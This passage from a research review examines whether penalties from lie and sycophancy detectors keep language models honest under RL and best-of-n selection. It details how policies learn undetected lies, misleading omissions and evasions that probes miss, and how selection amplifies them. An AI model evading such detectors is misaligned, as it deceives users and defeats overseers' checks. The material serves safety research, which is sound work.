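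They call these results preliminary, and a single policy accounts for at least part of the increase. If the effect is real, though, lowering the threshold is a less useful remedy. It costs money when experts review the flagged responses, and under a plain penalty it may also teach the policy to evade the detector.

### Random checks as an alternative

A developer could instead spend the expensive labels on responses chosen at random. Cundy and Gleave compare the two approaches by the average reward for a lie, assuming that the policy doesn't learn to evade the detector. A truthful response gets a reward of 1, so lying is the better strategy only if the average reward for a lie is higher than 1.

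In their main setting, where half the responses are lies, a detector with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1% uses 54,600 expensive labels for 120,000 responses. The average lie then earns −0.4. If the developer spread the same number of labels at random, it would earn about 0.64, so lying would not pay in either case. The detector's advantage appears when lies are rarer. If a tenth of responses are lies and the developer trains a cheaper detector on 300 of them, the whole scheme takes 18,000 labels. A lie still earns −0.4 with the detector, but about 1.55 with random checks. (The paper prints lower values for random checks, but its formula gives these, and the conclusions are the same.)

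The assumption that the policy doesn't adapt favours the detector over random checks, which a policy can't learn to evade by changing its wording because they are chosen without regard to the response. A developer could combine the two by sending experts the flagged responses and a random sample of the rest. If the experts checked a share c of unflagged lies, the average reward for an unflagged lie would be 2 − 3c, which is below the reward for the truth when c is above 1/3. Checking that share would be expensive if there were many responses, but even a much smaller sample would let the developer estimate how many lies the detector was missing.

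### Recommendations and limits

Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector with a TPR above 90% on the relevant kind of data, an off-policy algorithm, strong regularisation towards a trusted and honest reference model, and separate monitoring. The evidence is strongest for the high TPR. In the main experiment, policies trained at high TPRs were mostly honest with both algorithms, and with GRPO the result depended only weakly on β. The evidence for strong regularisation comes from a sweep at one TPR, with one model and one dataset.

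Whether a strong KL penalty keeps a model honest also depends on how honest the reference model is. Cundy and Gleave made their reference model by fine-tuning Llama on the preferred responses, nearly a third of which were lies when the detector's TPR was 68%. A model that had fully learned to imitate those responses would have lied nearly a third of the time, and a strong KL penalty would have kept the policy close to that rate. But the reference model's rate of lying hardly changed with the TPR. This surprised Cundy and Gleave, who suggest that one pass through such noisy data was too little for the model to learn the pattern. More thorough fine-tuning could have produced a more deceptive reference model, so a developer should measure how often the reference model lies before relying on a strong KL penalty.

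The starting model also helped, because Meta had already trained Llama to be honest. Cundy and Gleave caution that a model without chat training might behave differently. They doubt whether KL penalties as strong as theirs are practical for the largest models, since developers of reasoning models use ever lower values of β.

The simulated labellers make the results harder to generalise. Real raters disagree with one another, catch some lies without help, and care about more than honesty. Hollinsworth and colleagues also point out that the design sends the two responses in a pair to separate labellers, and that every comparison sets a truthful response against a deceptive one, while real preference data mostly pairs responses at random. Random pairing would produce many comparisons between two honest answers or two lies. A comparison between a flagged and an unflagged lie would train the reward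 model to favour undetected lies more directly than anything in the original data, so the TPR needed for honesty could well be higher.

Cundy and Gleave expect the detector's TPR, the amount of exploration and the KL penalty to matter on other datasets too, but they expect the exact TPR at which GRPO policies turn deceptive to differ. Their detector had the advantage of being trained on the same kind of data it later screened. They note that a developer may have too few examples of a model's own lies and may have to train the detector on lies from other sources, which would make its TPR during reinforcement learning harder to predict.

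## Does the protection hold for larger models and better reward models?

Cundy and Gleave think that good detectors kept the policy honest because the reward model never learned which lies went unflagged. A larger reward model learns more from the same labels, so it might learn which lies these are. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this by running the labelling scheme on five Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and six Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion. With weaker detectors, larger reward models did learn to favour undetected lies more, yet the policies trained against them lied less. All the main runs had the same limit on divergence, so they provide evidence about the effect of model size, not of harder optimisation.

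### Holding divergence at a target

Cundy and Gleave set the KL coefficient β and did not control the resulting divergence. The same β lets models of different sizes diverge from their reference models by different amounts, so a 70-billion-parameter policy might lie less than an 8-billion-parameter one only because it had stayed closer to its reference model. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore fixed the divergence at a target of 0.15, which is within the range of the earlier experiments, and varied only the detector's TPR for each model.

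During training, a feedback controller set β based on the current gap between the divergence and the target, the accumulated gap over earlier batches, and how fast the divergence was rising. β could not fall below 0.05, so the penalty still applied when the divergence was below the target. The measured divergence stayed close to 0.15.

The β the controller needed indicates how strongly the reward drew the policy away from the reference model. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, β averaged 0.23 when the detector's TPR was about 59%, and at one point reached 7.8. When the TPR was about 98%, β averaged 0.10. The policy can gain more from lying when the detector is weak, so keeping it close to the reference model requires a stronger penalty.

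### Less deception in larger models

At a true positive rate of 99%, undetected deception fell from 34% of responses for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. A lie counted as undetected if the probe gave it a probability below 99.9%, regardless of the threshold used during labelling. Using one cutoff makes the runs comparable, but the figures include some lies that a developer with a lower threshold would catch.

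Hollinsworth and colleagues checked for trends with the Jonckheere-Terpstra test, which measures whether a quantity tends to fall across ordered groups. For Llama, undetected deception fell significantly with model size at all five TPRs they tried, from 60% to 99%. At 80% and above, the result was strong (p ≤ 0.003) even without the 405-billion-parameter model. At the lower TPRs, it was marginal (p = 0.041) and depended on that model, which they had trained only once at each setting. For Qwen, the trend was clear at TPRs of 90% and 99% but not significant at 70% or below. The benefit of scale therefore applies mainly to developers who already have a good detector.

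The evaluation used 200 prompts, so sampling error alone means the largest model's true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 19%, rather than the measured 14%. GPT-4o judged the responses, and it had agreed with a human on 43 of 50 examples, so judging errors could make up a good part of a rate as low as 14%. The fall from 34% is probably too large for either problem to explain.

The measured rate of deception also depended on the judge's instructions. Hollinsworth and colleagues told the judge to count misleading omissions as deception and allowed it to call a response ambiguous. For an 8-billion-parameter policy trained at a TPR of 70%, the judge labelled 74% of responses deceptive under these instructions and 57.5% under Cundy and Gleave's original ones. A person who could not see either verdict agreed with the stricter one in 28 of 33 disagreements. The policy had often learned to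 play down bad news or change the subject instead of denying the news. Cundy and Gleave's figures for their most deceptive policies may therefore be too low.

### Why better reward models did not produce more lying

Scale could have strengthened or weakened the protection. A larger model's activations may separate lies from honest responses more cleanly, making the probe more accurate. But a larger reward model may also capture the cheap labeller's preference for undetected lies more accurately, which makes it easier for the policy to learn to evade the probe.

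Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the probe's false positive rate tended to fall with model size. At a TPR of 90%, it was below 3% for every model above 1 billion parameters. They also measured how often each reward model scored a randomly chosen undetected lie above a randomly chosen honest response. This share rose significantly with reward model size at TPRs of 80% or less. It showed no significant trend at higher TPRs, presumably because the labels contained too few undetected lies for even a large reward model to learn from.

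The reward model's preference did affect the policy. Within individual models, the correlation between this preference and the policy's undetected deception ranged from 0.52 to 0.87 for Llama and from 0.73 to 0.94 for Qwen. Larger reward models should therefore have produced more deceptive policies at low TPRs, unless something else offset this effect.

Better detection in larger models probably does not explain the measured trend, because the comparison holds the true positive rate (TPR) fixed. A detector with a TPR of 99% misses one lie in a hundred whether the model is large or small. The larger model's lower false positive rate reduces the number of expert labels needed but leaves the rewards unchanged. A developer who held the false positive rate fixed instead would get a higher TPR from a larger model, which would add to the measured trend.

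The model's honesty before reinforcement learning may be a better explanation. Before that training, the smallest models in the two families deceived in around 80% of their responses and the largest in under 20%, partly because small models invent facts that are not in the prompt. The policy stays near its reference model, so a more honest reference model should give a more honest policy.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this with a regression in each of 14 experimental settings. They predicted the final policy's undetected deception from the reward model's preference for undetected lies and the reference model's own undetected deception. Each coefficient gives the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, for a one-standard-deviation change in the predictor. Both coefficients were positive in every setting, and in 12 of the 14 they did not differ significantly. In the other two,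 the reward model's preference had the larger effect, with coefficients of about 0.80 and 0.85, and the reference model's deception had no clear effect.

This supports the view that honest reference models offset the growing bias of the reward models, but it does not establish that the two influences are equal. Some settings had very few runs (one had nine), so a test there would often miss a real difference. Model size could also have affected both predictors and the outcome. Hollinsworth and colleagues say the results suggest comparable causal effects.

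The training data may explain some of the reference models' honesty. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more efficiently from the same fine-tuning examples. Under the labelling rule, about 12.5% of the preferred responses at a TPR of 99% are lies, so a reference model that imitated them well would already lie about as rarely as the largest policy did. Reinforcement learning also contributed, since at TPRs of 90% and above the larger policies had less undetected deception than their reference models.

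The trend may not carry over to every model family if it depends on larger models being more honest to begin with. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, measured how often open models contradicted their stated beliefs under pressure, along with related behaviours such as hiding abilities. Larger models generally lied less, but the 120-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS lied in 41.7% of cases, compared with 25.6% for the 20-billion version.

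The test of better reward models could also have been more demanding. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained theirs for two passes through the data, compared with Cundy and Gleave's four, and softened the labels slightly to prevent overfitting. Deception changed less abruptly with the TPR than in the original experiments, and they think the most likely reasons are the shorter training and the control of divergence. A large reward model trained for longer might learn more about which lies go undetected.

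### Detectors trained on other data

So far, the detector has been trained on the same kind of data as the policy. A developer may have no labelled lies from the task, so Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained probes on two other datasets and applied them to DolusChat. One, MASK, contains instructions that pressure a model to say something false, often to protect a company or public figure. The other, TrueFalseFacts, contains simple statements such as "The largest flower in the world is the daisy."

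The table gives the share of honest responses that each detector wrongly flagged at a TPR of 90%, according to Hollinsworth and colleagues' summary of their work.

| Detector's training data | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43% to 67% |
| TrueFalseFacts | 14% | no result |

The transferred detectors produced policies about as honest as the original detector did, because the expensive labeller corrected the false alarms, but this raised the cost of labelling. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 responses are lies. A detector with a true positive rate of 90% sends 90 of them to the labeller. At a false positive rate of 0.3%, it also sends about 30 honest responses. At 67%, it sends about 6,600, so the labeller has to read about two-thirds of all the responses.

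The comparison also makes the transferred detectors look better than they would in practice, because it compares them at a TPR measured on DolusChat. A developer with no labelled lies from the new task could not measure that TPR and would have to guess the threshold.

Moving from DolusChat's pre-written text to a model's own text caused similar problems. Hollinsworth and colleagues had Llama write its own pairs of truthful and deceptive responses, instructing it to deceive where needed, and trained the policy on those. At high TPRs, a detector still trained on the pre-written responses wrongly flagged more than half of the 8-billion-parameter model's honest responses. Training the detector on the model's own text kept false positives low for the 70-billion-parameter model up to a TPR of 90%. But with weak detectors, at TPRs of about 60%, the policies still deceived in 84% of responses at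 8 billion parameters and 78% at 70 billion, so size gave little protection.

A detector can also have a high overall TPR while almost never catching one kind of lie. Some of the self-written lies were spontaneous, meaning the model had not been instructed to deceive. The probe separated instructed lies from honest responses almost perfectly, but at its working threshold it flagged only 9% of the spontaneous lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those from the 70-billion-parameter model. The larger model's spontaneous lies made up 122 of the 2,928 lies in the test set, so a detector could miss 98% of them, catch every other lie, and still have a TPR of 96%.

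Hollinsworth and colleagues do not treat this as strong evidence that the probe is broken, since several of the missed lies disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the honest version did. Other missed lies misled by omission, euphemism or selective framing. Missing such lies is a serious problem for an anti-manipulation penalty, because manipulation often takes those forms and the spontaneous lies are closest to what a policy would produce unprompted.

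Independent work on lie detectors is consistent with this. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned language models to recognise their own lies. After fine-tuning, the chance that a lie scored above an honest response rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds. Adding more varied lies to the training set did not help. Transfer seemed to depend on surface similarity between the new lies and the training lies. A detector trained on models that denied being able to draw with text characters also worked on models that deliberately played chess badly, but detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost never recognised deliberate underperformance.

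Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested whether lie detectors work better on more capable models. Across 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors did when a prompt told the model to lie. They then trained 13 models to keep a secret. One, for example, assumed that the user was female and chose feminine word endings in French translations, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. On these models, the balanced accuracy of the three detectors that used activations or output probabilities fell from 81–85% to 50–65%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the TPR and the share of honest responses correctly passed, so guessing scores 50%.

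A fourth detector, which read the models' written reasoning, scored 82%, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose reasoning revealed the secret. According to their summary of *Did you lie?*, their best probe still worked when a prompt induced the gender secret and failed only when training had instilled it. Reinforcement learning also instils behaviour through training, which suggests that a TPR measured on prompted lies could be too optimistic for the lies a policy learns. The analogy is imperfect because Cooney and colleagues trained their models to imitate written examples and never optimised them against a detector.

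### Rejecting flagged responses without expert review

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a variant that Cundy and Gleave had tried with mixed results. In this variant, every flagged response earns −1 without an expert check, so the developer needs labelled lies only to build the detector.

At TPRs of 90% and above, both versions led to undetected deception in roughly 10 to 20% of responses. Results were noisier at lower TPRs. The two versions differ only in how they treat honest responses that are falsely flagged, so they should give similar results when false positives are rare. In one test of an 8-billion-parameter model, Hollinsworth and colleagues set the threshold low enough to catch every lie, and the probe still flagged only 10.3% of honest responses.

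Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested Cundy and Gleave's suggestion that frequent false positives help the policy evade the detector. The detector they used, trained on MASK, wrongly flagged about half of the 8-billion-parameter model's honest responses at a true positive rate of 99%. Undetected deception stayed close to its level under expert review, so they did not reproduce the earlier increase.

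They suggest, without having tested it, that plainly honest answers still earned more on average than doubtful ones. A calculation from the labelling rule supports this. When the detector flags both responses in a pair, each earns −1 and either is equally likely to be preferred, but when it flags only the lie, the honest response is preferred 88% of the time. If false alarms hit half of the honest responses at random, the honest response is still preferred in about 69% of all comparisons. A reward model trained on these noisier labels would still learn to prefer honesty. But in practice false alarms are not random. If they fell mostly on one kind of honest answer, such as frank admissions of failure, the policy could learn to avoid such answers while its overall deception rate barely changed.

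### Optimisation strength stayed the same

A 405-billion-parameter policy that deceives in 14% of its responses at the target divergence might deceive far more often if a developer let it diverge further from the reference model.

The only runs at other divergences are in an appendix, where Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with a constant β. The divergence then varied between model sizes. It was also larger at low TPRs, because the policy could earn more reward from undetected lies for the same KL penalty. The curves for undetected deception were almost the same as before, so the controller probably did not cause the trend with model size.

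These runs are weak evidence that divergence itself doesn't matter. There were few of them (the regression had five usable data points), and divergence changed along with model size and TPR. When Cundy and Gleave changed only β, at a TPR of about 68%, deception changed a great deal. The appendix does show that a constant β lets the policy move furthest when the detector is weakest, a practical drawback that a target divergence avoids.

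It is also unclear how tight the limit of 0.15 was, because Hollinsworth and colleagues do not specify whether they summed the divergence over each response or averaged it over tokens. Their results suggest an average. In the 8-billion-parameter run at a TPR of 70%, the reference model deceived in 47% of responses and the policy in 74%. By the inequality for sets of responses given earlier, this change alone requires a divergence of at least 0.15 nats per response. A limit of 0.15 on the whole response would have left no room for other changes, but Llama policies also began to use stock closing questions. The smallest Qwen policy came to open nearly every response with "Unfortunately", which such a limit would have allowed only if Qwen's reference model already opened about three quarters of its responses that way.

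If 0.15 is an average per token, a 50-token response could diverge by 7.5 nats. The earlier bounds assumed a limit of 0.15 nats for the whole response, so they would not apply to these runs. At 7.5 nats, the inequality would allow a kind of lie that made up only 0.1% of the reference model's responses to make up all of the policy's. The larger policies' honesty would then depend little on the limit and much more on what the reward model and the reference model had learned.

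## How far can best-of-n be pushed with a penalty in place?

A limit on the number of samples is easier to interpret than a KL target, because best-of-n can make any single reply at most n times as likely. Papadatos and Freedman tested a sycophancy penalty with n up to 32 and found that it reduced sycophancy throughout that range. But a test with 32 samples reveals little about replies that evade the penalty if the model rarely writes them, and a larger n makes those replies more likely to be selected.

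### A penalty on flattery

Papadatos and Freedman asked OpenChat-3.5, an open language model, to comment on poems. For each poem, they prompted it once with no opinion from the user, once with a user who really liked the poem, and once with a user who really disliked it. GPT-4 then judged whether the comments for each opinionated user were more positive than those written with no user opinion. The positivity gap is the percentage of comments judged more positive when the user liked the poem, minus the percentage when the user disliked it. It is about zero if the user's opinion has no effect and 100 points if the model always follows it.

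For scale, Starling-LM, a model made by further training OpenChat-3.5 with reinforcement learning, was tested on 200 poems. Its comments were more positive than the neutral ones 70% of the time when the user liked the poem and 7% of the time when the user disliked it, a gap of 63 points. If the user's opinion had no effect, both figures would be about 50%, so most of the gap came from harsher comments when the user disliked the poem.

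The penalty came from a linear probe on the reward model's activations, trained and tested on only 398 examples. Some examples were about matters of opinion, where agreeing with the user counted as sycophantic. A probe trained only on those learned to flag all agreement, so Papadatos and Freedman added questions with a right answer, for which they labelled agreement as sycophantic only when the user was wrong. The final probe classified 94% of held-out examples correctly.

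Papadatos and Freedman subtracted the probe's score with a weight λ that made the penalty's standard deviation 0.75 times that of the original reward. If both scores were normally distributed and uncorrelated, best-of-32 on the original reward would raise that reward by about 2.07 standard deviations. With the penalty, it would raise the reward by 1.66 and lower the sycophancy score by 1.24, so the reward gain would be about a fifth smaller. If flattering comments also earned higher rewards, the penalty would reduce sycophancy less, and above a correlation of 0.75, best-of-32 would raise the sycophancy score despite the penalty. The ratio on the test prompts may have differed from 0.75, because they calibrated λ on comments for users who gave no opinion.

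On 300 poems, selecting with UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, widened the positivity gap as n grew. With the penalty, the gap shrank instead. In the worked example with a 90% detector, total deception had passed its starting level by n = 11. The better result on the poems suggests that the sycophantic comments the probe missed were rarer than the undetected lies in that example, or earned less reward.

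GPT-4's judgements are separate from the probe's score, so they are stronger evidence than a falling score alone. But they were noisy, and in a trial on 20 poems GPT-4 changed its answer 17.5% of the time when the order of the two comments was swapped. Papadatos and Freedman therefore ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

The gap measures tone but not whether the comments are useful. In the probe's training examples about poems, the non-sycophantic comments were neutral, so the probe may have learned partly to favour bland feedback. Selecting bland comments for everyone would shrink the gap without making the model more candid. Papadatos and Freedman leave the trade-off between control and performance to future work.

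Best-of-n was also tested against Starling-RM, the 7-billion-parameter reward model used to train Starling-LM. It reduced sycophancy even without a penalty, and the penalty reduced it further. Yet Starling-LM was slightly more sycophantic than OpenChat-3.5. These comparisons used only 100 poems, and the increase was small enough to be noise. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a penalty that works in best-of-n will work in reinforcement learning, even with the same reward model.

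### What 32 samples leave untested

Best-of-32 is at most about 2.5 nats from the reference model, while Gao and colleagues went to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, with ordinary reward models. The difference matters most for rare responses. Suppose that once in 10,000 responses the model writes a flattering comment that the probe misses, and that such a comment always gets the highest penalised reward. Best-of-32 would return one for about 0.3% of poems, and best-of-60,000 for 99.8%.

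The experiment could not have detected the first of these rates. With 300 poems, sampling error on each of the two figures that make up the positivity gap can be nearly 6 percentage points. Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as frequent, so an evasion that appears in less than about 0.2% of responses before selection would not show up reliably at n = 32.

A developer has limited reason to go as far as 60,000 samples, though. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that, when true rewards are normally distributed, even a perfect selector gains at most √(2 log n) standard deviations from n samples. The exact gain is about 2.1 standard deviations at n = 32 and 4.3 at n = 60,000. Going from 32 samples to 60,000 would only double the maximum gain, but it would raise the limit on how common a rare evasion could become from 32 times its rate in the reference model to 60,000 times.

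### Selection and retraining

Best-of-n leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model does not learn from the probe's mistakes. It only selects from responses the model would sometimes write anyway, so it cannot create new ways of evading the probe. With enough samples, though, it will find any existing evasion that the penalised reward favours.

This changes if developers train the model on the selected responses. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) reports that best-of-n is widely used this way during post-training. Suppose the model learns to reproduce the output of best-of-32 exactly, and the developer then applies best-of-32 to the new model. Each of the 32 new responses is already equivalent to the best of 32, so the selected one is equivalent to the best of 1,024. A third round is equivalent to best-of-32,768, although the developer has drawn only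 96 samples per prompt.

An evasion that starts at one response in 10,000 and always wins would make up 0.3% of responses after one round, 10% after two and 96% after three. A developer could catch the evasion by having people who know the facts review responses between rounds. Reviewing 300 responses would give about a 62% chance of finding at least one evasion after the first round, and would almost certainly turn up several after the second.

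In practice, fine-tuning also imitates the selected responses imperfectly, so a response can become more than n times as likely in a single round. The model may generalise from the selected examples and write evasions it almost never wrote before. Li and colleagues saw a related effect in their multiplication experiment, where rewarding a wrong answer on one problem made it more likely on others.

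### Choosing n with labelled examples

The effects of best-of-n are easier to predict than those of KL-regularised training because best-of-n involves no training. Shapira and colleagues note that their reweighting formula describes best-of-n exactly, whereas the formula for KL-regularised training describes an idealised result. A developer who has responses with both a proxy score and a trustworthy label can calculate the average true quality at any n up to roughly the number of responses.

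Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, turn this into a procedure called HedgeTune. It converts each proxy score into a percentile u between 0 and 1, and then solves for the n at which

∫ V(u)·(1 + n·log u)·uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

where V(u) is the average true reward at that percentile. A small increase in n makes responses above the percentile e^(−1/n) more likely and the others less likely. At n = 32 the dividing line is about the 97th percentile. The equation finds the point at which this shift stops improving the average true reward.

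In their illustration, the true reward peaks at the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the top. The average true reward is highest when n is 12 or 13, and by n = 80 it is less than half its maximum.

If honesty were the only goal, the method would choose n = 2 in the worked example with a 90% detector, and only n = 3 with a 99% detector. A few samples are enough to avoid most flagged lies, and after that selection mainly finds undetected ones. Developers also use best-of-n to improve usefulness, so they would probably want a larger n. The true reward therefore has to include both usefulness and honesty, and the developer has to decide how to weigh them.

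The average true reward can change direction more than once as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues claim that it does so at most once for any bounded true reward, which is too strong. Suppose the good responses lie between the 50th and 80th proxy percentiles and in the top 0.1%, and all others are bad. The share of good responses selected would rise from 30% at n = 1 to 39% at n = 2, fall to 3% at n = 30 and reach 63% at n = 1,000. The claim holds if true reward rises and then falls as the proxy percentile increases. Calculating the whole curve is safer than looking for one turning point.

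They also tested two softer forms of selection:

- **Soft best-of-n** draws n responses and picks one at random, with higher-scoring responses more likely to win. A second setting controls how strongly the score matters.
- **Best-of-Poisson** draws a random number of responses and keeps the best. If the rewards are uniformly distributed, its divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average reward. A developer could use it to preview the ideal result of KL-regularised training without training a model.

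In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and reversed the relationship between proxy and true reward among the top-scoring ones. Even when they reversed it for only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen setting did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

A more realistic experiment followed the set-up of Coste and colleagues, with small proxy models and 12,600 responses to each prompt. Overoptimisation was more pronounced when the proxies had noisy labels or less training data. Soft best-of-n could reach the same peak as ordinary best-of-n and then stay nearly level. Some proxies were so poor that any selection made the responses worse, and n = 1 was best. In a few cases, the true reward fell or stayed flat at first and rose only at large n.

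Labels are the main expense of these methods. Khalaf and colleagues used a gold reward model, which can score millions of responses, but a developer has no equally cheap and reliable source of labels for deception. A developer can save labels by running best-of-n on a few hundred prompts and reviewing only the winners, which takes the same number of reviews at n = 1,000 as at n = 10. But the winners may include responses that fool both the reviewers and the detector, especially if the original reward came from people similar to the reviewers.

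### Selection that tolerates more samples

Even with good labels, best-of-n uses one number for two purposes. A larger n gives the developer a better chance of drawing an excellent response, but also makes selection more aggressive. Huang and colleagues show the conflict in a bound on how far best-of-n can fall short of a better policy. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, the shortfall is at most

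C/n + √(n·ε²)

where ε² is the proxy's mean squared error over the reference model's responses. C is one plus the χ² divergence of the better policy from the reference model, so it is large when good responses are rare. The first term shrinks as n grows, and the second increases. Huang and colleagues also construct cases where the shortfall really does grow with the second term.

If the proxy's only errors are undetected lies that all earn the same excess reward, ε² is proportional to the share of lies the detector misses. A detector that misses a tenth as many lies therefore allows ten times as many samples for the same second term. The two detectors in the worked example also differed by a factor of ten.

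Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two purposes. It aims to multiply each response's probability under the reference model by

max(0, (R(y) − c)/β)

where β here is the weight on χ² divergence and c is set so that the probabilities sum to one. The algorithm estimates c from a batch of responses, then goes through responses one at a time and accepts each with a probability proportional to this factor. The factor grows linearly with the reward, whereas in KL-regularised training it grows exponentially. More samples make the result closer to this fixed distribution, so beyond a certain point they do not make selection more aggressive. Performance can still fall somewhat as n grows, but Huang and colleagues prove a minimum that it will not fall below.

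In the worked example with β = 0.1, undetected lies would make up 11% of responses with the 90% detector and 1.1% with the 99% detector, however many samples the developer drew. Ordinary best-of-8,192 would return almost only undetected lies with either detector. But with the 90% detector and β below 0.01, this method would also return only undetected lies.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with n = 8,192, a KL divergence of about 8 nats by the usual formula. The table shows the relative change in accuracy for Mistral-7B on a set of school mathematics problems, with the reward models listed from smallest (1.4 billion parameters) to largest (8 billion).

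| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12% | +4% |
| Gemma-RM | +22% | +25% |
| Llama-RM | +58% | +57% |
| ArmoRM | +64% | +53% |

The cautious method prevented harm with the weakest reward model but lost some of the benefit with the strongest. The comparison also favours the cautious method, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for each case but kept n fixed at 8,192. When they tuned n as well, best-of-n performed similarly to the cautious method. Their theory predicts this for tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, and they expect a larger difference on tasks with finer grades of quality.

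Neither Khalaf and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues tested a penalty on deception or sycophancy. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) comes closer to the subject, with a controlled sycophancy experiment on trivia questions. It checks the correct answers against web sources before measuring any model, so the labels do not depend on a detector. Its main set has 58 questions with confirmed answers, a small sample for finding evasions that work only on unusual prompts.

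It is unclear whether anyone has repeated Papadatos and Freedman's experiment at a larger n, but it looks feasible. Drawing 8,192 comments for each of their three prompts on 300 poems would take about 7.4 million responses. Khalaf and colleagues reused a dataset of 12.6 million responses, although a smaller model wrote them. The cost of judging would not grow with n, because GPT-4 compares only the selected comments. At the $0.04 per query that Papadatos and Freedman paid, measuring the gap at one value of n would cost about $48.

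## Can stopping early, or filtering the data, keep manipulation out?

A developer can predict the effect of any n in best-of-n from one set of labelled responses. The effect of further training can't be predicted this way, because every update changes what the policy writes. A developer who plans to stop early therefore needs a signal during training that manipulation has begun to rise. The detector used for the penalty can't reliably provide this signal, because its flags become rarer whether the policy is becoming more honest or learning to evade detection.

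### A detector kept out of training

One remedy is a held-out detector, whose scores never affect the reward. Whether it works depends on which lies it catches. Take the earlier worked example, where the training detector catches 90% of the reference model's lies, and suppose training passes through the policies that lower and lower values of β would produce. The developer also runs two held-out detectors, each flagging 1% of honest responses. Detector A catches 80% of lies, whether or not the training detector catches them. Detector B catches 90% of the lies that the training detector catches, but only 10% of the lies that the training detector misses.

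| | True deception | Flagged by training detector | Flagged by A | Flagged by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 9% | 8.9% | 9.1% |
| β = 1.04 | 4.2% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 2.5% |
| β = 0.436 | 10% | 0.1% | 8.9% | 2.0% |

With detector A, the developer would see deception fall by more than half and then rise again, and could go back to the best saved version. With detector B, the number of flags keeps falling while deception more than doubles. Yet B catches 82% of the reference model's lies, slightly more than A, so a true positive rate measured before training does not show which detector will monitor better. The developer should test candidates on lies that the training detector misses.

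A held-out detector also becomes less reliable the more it is used to choose models. Choosing among twenty saved versions selects only weakly for lies that the detector misses. But if the developer keeps changing the settings and retraining until the detector stops flagging lies, that process selects more strongly for lies it misses.

Human reviewers are the other option, and they can review a manageable number of responses when deception is fairly common. If they review 300 responses when the deception rate is at its 4.2% minimum and another 300 after it has doubled, they should find about 13 lies and then about 25, a difference just large enough to be unlikely by chance. A harder problem is that reviewers can be fooled too. Williams and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that RLHF can teach models to mislead human annotators on factual and coding questions. Reviewers therefore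 need access to the facts, preferably more of them than the people whose ratings trained the model had.

### Stopping when the reward rises too slowly

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping rule that needs no labels during training. Instead, the developer sets an upper limit θ in advance on the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward.

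The angle between two reward functions comes from treating a policy as a list of how often it takes each action in each situation. The policy's average reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that situation. Every reward function therefore has a direction in which it rises fastest, and the angle is between the two functions' directions. Two reward functions at 0° rank all policies identically. If the angle is 90°, changing the policy in the direction that raises one reward fastest leaves the other unchanged.

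Now suppose an update moves the policy at an angle φ to the proxy's direction. The proxy then rises at cos φ times the fastest possible rate. The true reward can fall only if the move is more than 90° away from the true reward's direction, and this is impossible as long as φ + θ is below 90°. So the rule is to stop as soon as

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ · (largest possible gain per unit of distance)

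The paper's pseudocode reverses this inequality, but its formal result states it correctly. At θ = 10°, training may continue until the proxy's rate of increase falls to 17% of the fastest possible rate. The threshold is 50% at 30° and 87% at 60°. The rate falls during training because frequencies cannot drop below zero. Once the policy has eliminated some action, it has to turn away from the proxy's direction to gain anything more.

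The rule handles the worked example well if the developer knows the right angle. With honest answers, flagged lies and undetected lies as the three possible actions, the penalised reward and true honesty are 79° apart. Moving straight towards the proxy replaces every five flagged lies with one honest answer and four undetected lies. When the flagged lies run out, 91.8% of responses are honest and 8.2% are undetected lies, so total lies are slightly below the original 10%. After that, the proxy can rise only if undetected lies replace honest answers, and it would rise at 33% of the fastest rate. The rule stops training at this point because 33% is below sin 79°, which is 98%.

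A developer who assumed that every unflagged response was honest would calculate an angle of 19° instead. The threshold would then be exactly 33%, the rule would never stop training, and the policy would end up producing only undetected lies. Karwowski and colleagues warn more generally that if the angle θ is too small, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

They suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data behind the proxy, or directly from expert judgement. Expert judgement is a problem for language models because, when a model answers a single prompt, the angle gives equal weight to every possible response, including the vast majority that the reference model would never write. Experts would presumably judge responses the model does write. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* has the same problem, although it uses correlation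 instead of the angle. A correlation measured on the reference policy doesn't constrain the reward for behaviour that policy never shows, such as a new kind of manipulation.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small simulated worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. Without it, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,400 cases. The rule prevented every such decline, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when the angle was small. They recommend the method for cases where avoiding a decline is essential, and manipulation is arguably one of them.

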